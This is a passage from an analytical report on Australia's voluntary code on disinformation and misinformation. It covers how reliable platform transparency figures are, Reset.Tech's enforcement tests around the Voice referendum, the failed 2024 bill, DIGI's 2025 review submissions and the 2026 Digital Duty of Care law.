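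ACMA concluded in 2024 that Meta's numbers appeared to cover only harmful health misinformation. Meta attributed the 2023 drop to changes in its policy on such content as concern about COVID-19 receded, so a post it would have removed in 2022 might have been allowed a year later. The steep fall is therefore weak evidence of how well Meta enforced its rules, or of how much political misinformation was on Facebook.

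YouTube's tenfold increase in reported removals in 2023 is also misleading. Google had previously reported removals under its misinformation policy, but that year, without explaining the change, it combined them with removals for spam, deceptive practices and scams.

Even with a stable definition, a fall could have several causes. People might have posted less misinformation, or the platform might have stopped more of it before publication, become worse at finding it, or become less willing to remove it. Some companies told ACMA that better moderation systems explained the change. That may be true, but a company that had cut its moderation staff could report the same fall.

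Platforms can also label a false post or show it to fewer people instead of removing it, and ACMA encourages them to consider these options because they restrict speech less. But the companies provide few figures on them, so a platform that switched from removing posts to labelling them might inform users better while appearing to do less.

### Testing the platforms against their own rules

A more direct approach is to find posts that break a platform's rules and see what happens to them. *Functioning or Failing* (Farthing and Dawkins, 2024) reports a series of such tests that Reset.Tech Australia ran around the Voice referendum, with funding from the Susan McKinnon Foundation. Reset.Tech judged each platform by its own policies, so it did not have to decide what the platform ought to prohibit.

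Two of the tests used posts with false claims about the electoral process, such as the claim that the referendum was rigged. Fact-checkers had already rejected these claims. The researchers watched the posts for a week, then reported them to the platforms and watched again. The table shows the share of posts that disappeared or received a label.

| Platform | Posts in test | Before reporting | After reporting |
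|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TikTok, first test | 25 | 4% | 32% |
| TikTok, second test | 22 | 5% | 9% |
| Facebook, first test | 24 | 4% | 0% |
| Facebook, second test | 35 | 6% | 0% |
| X, first test | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| X, second test | 50 | 2% | 0% |

The period after reporting was two weeks in the first test and one week in the second. The results may overstate how much the platforms did, since some posts were probably deleted by their authors. The samples are also small, and TikTok's 32 per cent represents only about eight posts.

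The evidence is strongest for X and TikTok. X's policy was to remove or label such posts, and TikTok's was to remove them, so anyone could see when the platforms had not done so. Facebook's policy was to reduce the posts' prevalence, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Farthing and Dawkins found that the posts continued to gain reach, but this can happen even if Facebook shows them to fewer people than it otherwise would.

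The group also checked whether platforms were acting against legitimate political speech. It followed 800 posts using the hashtags #VoteYes and #VoteNo on Facebook and X for four weeks. At most 0.25 per cent of the posts on Facebook and 2 per cent of those on X appeared to have been treated unjustifiably. On this evidence, the platforms were far more likely to leave up false claims about voting than to interfere with ordinary campaigning.

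For the advertising test, the researchers submitted 60 advertisements containing electoral misinformation, including one that gave the referendum date as 31 November, and cancelled them before they could run. The platforms approved 56. X and Google each approved all 15 of theirs, and Facebook approved 19 of 20. Facebook rejected the other because the researchers had declared it political without registering as political advertisers, not because it was false. TikTok approved seven of ten, rejected one and did not review the other two.

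Some platforms responded that a later check would have caught the advertisements. Farthing and Dawkins replied that this claim contradicted the companies' public descriptions of their approval process and the group's earlier research. Since the advertisements never ran, the test cannot rule out a later check, but it shows that obvious falsehoods could pass the first one.

In a third experiment, on recommendations, five of six fake accounts on TikTok and X began to receive mostly Yes or mostly No content after a few hundred posts or videos. This evidence is much weaker because six accounts are too few to show how common this was among real users.

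Farthing and Dawkins concluded that the transparency reports did not accurately describe how well the platforms' systems worked. In its report, for example, TikTok stated that it did not allow political advertising, with limited exceptions. This accurately described its policy, and a reviewer could have confirmed it from public sources. But somebody had to submit an advertisement telling people they could vote by text message to discover that TikTok would approve it.

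## The 2025 review of the code and what followed

In 2024 the Australian government tried to give ACMA the power to demand information that outside researchers could not obtain. The attempt failed, so the voluntary code was still Australia's main instrument on misinformation when DIGI began reviewing it in 2025.

### The failed 2024 bill

The Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024 would have let ACMA collect information from platforms, whether or not they had signed the code, and register and enforce industry codes. Platforms would also have had to publish their policies on false content, their plans for helping users recognise it, and the results of their risk assessments. Daniel Angus of the Queensland University of Technology explained that the bill covered only false content likely to cause or contribute to "serious harm", for example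 to an election or public health.

A Senate committee set out the arguments in the chapter *Transparency, integrity and compliance measures for digital platform providers* of its report on the bill. ACMA said the code had "no regulatory backstop" to make companies join or hold them to their promises. The communications department thought platforms had too little incentive to act on their own. The eSafety Commissioner considered it reasonable to ask companies how they enforced their own rules, and said "we don't really know" whether their measures against false content worked.

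Many opponents were worried about free speech. The Australian Christians party said the bill would let the government silence dissent, and the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, objected that users could not appeal against ACMA's decisions. Australian Christians also complained about an exemption for government content, which the government had already removed from the 2023 draft. Snap argued that complex regulation favours the largest firms, and DIGI opposed compulsory media literacy plans because it thought the government should develop one coordinated policy.

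The bill passed the House of Representatives, but the government abandoned it in November 2024 because it lacked Senate support, according to a government statement on CommsRoom.

### Whether to drop misinformation from the code

DIGI (2025) said in June that its review would consider ACMA's recommendations on reporting, governance and complaints. When the consultation opened on 30 September, however, its first question was whether the code should cover misinformation at all. DIGI also asked whether signatories could agree on common metrics, how to improve complaints handling, and what the Administration Sub-committee should do. Submissions closed on 3 November, about five weeks after the consultation opened, although DIGI's *Consultation opens on review of the Australian Code of Practice* (2025) gives the period as six weeks.

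UTS (2025) summarised the arguments in DIGI's discussion paper on both sides of the question about scope. The case for narrowing the code was that judging online content is complex and subjective, especially on contentious political subjects. DIGI also pointed out that the code applies only to platforms, although the media, advertisers, influencers and politicians help spread misinformation too.

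The argument about subjectivity has some merit. If someone posts that a proposed tax will destroy thousands of jobs, a moderator may not be able to tell whether the claim is false or just a pessimistic forecast. If 500 fake accounts post it within an hour, the platform can remove them for being fake without deciding whether the claim is true. But platforms would still have to make some judgements about truth under a narrower code, because the code's definition of disinformation also requires the content to be verifiably false, misleading or deceptive.

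DIGI argued against narrowing the code on the grounds that intent is hard to determine and that a broad code is flexible and provides more transparency and accountability. The first point is weaker than it looks, since the code separates disinformation from misinformation mainly by how it spreads rather than by intent. However, outsiders usually cannot see coordination any better than they can see intent.

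In their reply, *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, media-literacy researchers Notley, Park and colleagues (2025) wrote that it is extremely hard to tell disinformation from misinformation once ordinary users have shared a claim on several platforms. For example, a network of fake accounts might post a false voting date that most people then see because their relatives shared it. Under a narrower code, it would be unclear whether a platform had to act on the relatives' posts, which could mislead just as many voters.

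UTS argued that platforms already remove and demote posts under their own misinformation policies, and that their algorithms promote misinformation because it attracts attention. If misinformation were taken out of the code, platforms could still restrict speech but would no longer have to account for these decisions under the code. This is a good answer to the free-speech case for narrowing the code, at least while it requires companies to explain their policies and doesn't tell them which lawful posts to delete.

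Narrowing the code would also have a large effect on oversight. Most of the removals and labels in the transparency reports come from misinformation policies or fact-checking, which companies apply without first establishing that a post is part of a coordinated campaign. Signatories could stop reporting many of these figures. The complaint against X might have failed under a narrower code, since it concerned a missing tool for reporting political misinformation.

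### What the public wants from platforms

Notley and colleagues supported their case with national surveys. In one, 80 per cent of adults said that misinformation on social media needed to be addressed, 8 per cent disagreed and the rest were unsure. Of those who wanted action, 91 per cent thought platforms should monitor, label and remove misinformation, and 87 per cent wanted laws to make platforms remove it when it could be harmful. The submission presents these last two figures as the views of all adults. If only the 80 per cent were asked, they equal about 73 and 70 per cent of all adults, which are still large majorities.

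These answers show that narrowing the code would be unpopular, but not that people agree on what counts as misinformation. Disagreement over that definition did much to weaken support for the 2024 bill.

The researchers also tested whether more than 2,000 adults could verify information online. Only 3 per cent passed, and about 40 per cent of those who had said they were confident scored zero. These results are a reason not to leave the problem to users, and they suggest that reports from the public will be an unreliable guide to what is false.

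Notley and colleagues wanted the code to give users more control over their feeds and more information about why they see particular content. They also wanted DIGI's members to fund media-literacy programs designed by independent experts. They work in media literacy, so they have some stake in the second request.

### The gap between a report and a complaint

The most important proposal on complaints came from the UTS Centre for Media Transition. In its submission, UTS (2025) distinguished users' reports to platforms about content from complaints under the code, which concern a company's systems. The code gives users no way to pursue a report that fails. UTS wanted the code to cover reports that a platform does not resolve the first time, and urged DIGI and the signatories to develop internal and external complaint handling.

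According to ACMA's survey results from November 2025, *Majority of Australians encountering misinformation online*, 72 per cent of adults who used a digital platform in the first half of 2025 believed they had encountered misinformation there. Twenty-three per cent had reported their most recent encounter to the platform, up from 20 per cent in 2024.

Of the people who reported something and knew the outcome, 30 per cent said the platform had told them that the content did not break its rules, down from 52 per cent a year earlier. Platforms may have started to uphold more reports, users may have become better at choosing what to report, or platforms may have changed their rules. Some of the rejected reports were probably about content that the platforms were right to leave up, because ACMA's definition of misinformation included propaganda and conspiracy theories, and respondents decided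 for themselves what they had seen.

Even so, these are the people who would use an appeal. If the company tells the woman in Brisbane that the video she reported about voting by text message breaks no rule, under UTS's proposal she could ask it to review that decision and then go to an outside body.

An outside body that heard such appeals would have to look at individual posts, which the sub-committee avoided in the X case. It could check only whether the company had applied its own policy correctly, as Reset.Tech Australia did in its tests. This would still be contentious during an election, and much more expensive than deciding two complaints in several years. The 2024 bill took a similar approach to the first stage, since it would have let ACMA set rules for how platforms handle complaints about misinformation. ACCAN had wanted to go further by letting users take any complaint about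 a platform to an independent body such as the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman.

### Metrics and the Administration Sub-committee

UTS told DIGI that signatories should put more effort into meaningful figures rather than reduce their reporting. It suggested that they provide more data with more context, explain their fact-checking better and give researchers more access.

In *Submission to the 2025 Review of the Australian Code of Practice*, Bailo, Flew and colleagues (2025) at the University of Sydney argued that the code mixes up two kinds of harm. One is harm to a person who sees dangerous content, such as someone who stops taking medicine because of a false post. The other is the gradual decline in the quality of information available to everyone. They proposed holding platforms accountable for the first through content moderation. For the second, platforms would contribute to shared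 monitoring with a "persona-based measurement system", which would collect some evidence independently.

In this kind of research, a persona is usually a test account that behaves like a certain type of user, such as a retired man in Perth who follows fishing pages and political news. Researchers can record what the platform recommends to each persona and compare the results. Reset.Tech Australia tried something similar with six accounts during the Voice referendum. A permanent system with hundreds of personas could show changes over time. But personas only approximate real people, and someone would still have to decide which recommended posts were false.

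UTS also opposed a proposal to treat the Administration Sub-committee as purely advisory. It wanted the committee to keep its oversight of the code, with paid public members chosen through an open process. If the committee could only advise, DIGI and the companies could disregard its concerns about an unverified claim in a transparency report. An open appointment process would also reduce DIGI's control over who the independent members are, although signatories would presumably keep their seats.

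### No published outcome

As of early December 2026, 13 months after submissions closed, DIGI does not appear to have published a revised code or a decision on the review. In March 2026, DIGI's web page for the consultation, *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation Review* (2025), still contained a promise of updates on next steps.

DIGI's annual report of June 2026 gives the best indication of the review's result. According to MLex, DIGI said that updated rules "this year" would require platforms to explain their algorithms better, label AI-generated content and formally support election integrity. The first change would partly meet Notley and colleagues' request. MLex's summary does not mention any change to complaints handling, the committees or common metrics, or whether misinformation will stay in the code. In November 2026 Telecompaper still referred to a "disinformation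 and misinformation code", but it was covering ACMA's report on the existing arrangements, so the name is only weak evidence of the code's future scope.

Adobe left the list of signatories during this period. DIGI named it as one of eight signatories when the consultation opened, but it is not among the seven companies in MLex's summary. Neither Adobe nor DIGI seems to have publicly given a reason. Adobe probably withdrew voluntarily, since there is no sign of a complaint against it.

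### The Digital Duty of Care law

On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed a law that requires internet companies to act against harmful content and features. Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in a year and carries fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue. Parliament did not create DIGI's code, and the signatories can keep it going alongside the new law. Reuters also says the law replaces "a patchwork of online codes of conduct", but this more likely refers to the mandatory industry codes under the Online Safety Act, which deal with material such as child sexual exploitation.

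The law probably leaves most misinformation to the code. *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (The Point, 2026) describes a duty to provide a safe online environment in which Australians are protected from "seriously harmful material and conduct". *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) gives as examples threats of violence and rape and, for children, pornography and content about suicide and eating disorders. A false post that encourages a teenager to starve herself could therefore fall under the law, but because of the harm it may cause rather than because it is false. A post giving the wrong date for an election would be much harder to bring under the law.

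UTS (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the exposure draft in September. It thought the duty could conceivably extend to any type of risk, but found "little to suggest" that it would cover risks to democracy or electoral integrity in practice, because the draft defined a safe online environment narrowly. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, treats these risks as central.

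The Senate inquiry somewhat supports this reading. The first two chapters of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) cover the bill's provisions and the duty itself, and neither has a heading on misinformation. But this is not conclusive, because the definitions of serious harm could still cover false content. The House of Representatives had also amended the bill by then, so UTS's analysis of the draft may not apply to every part of the final Act.

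The committee lists provisions on researchers' access to data and on "sock puppet identities", meaning fake accounts. These provisions might help with the kind of measurement the Sydney group proposed, but only if the Act lets researchers use them to study misinformation.
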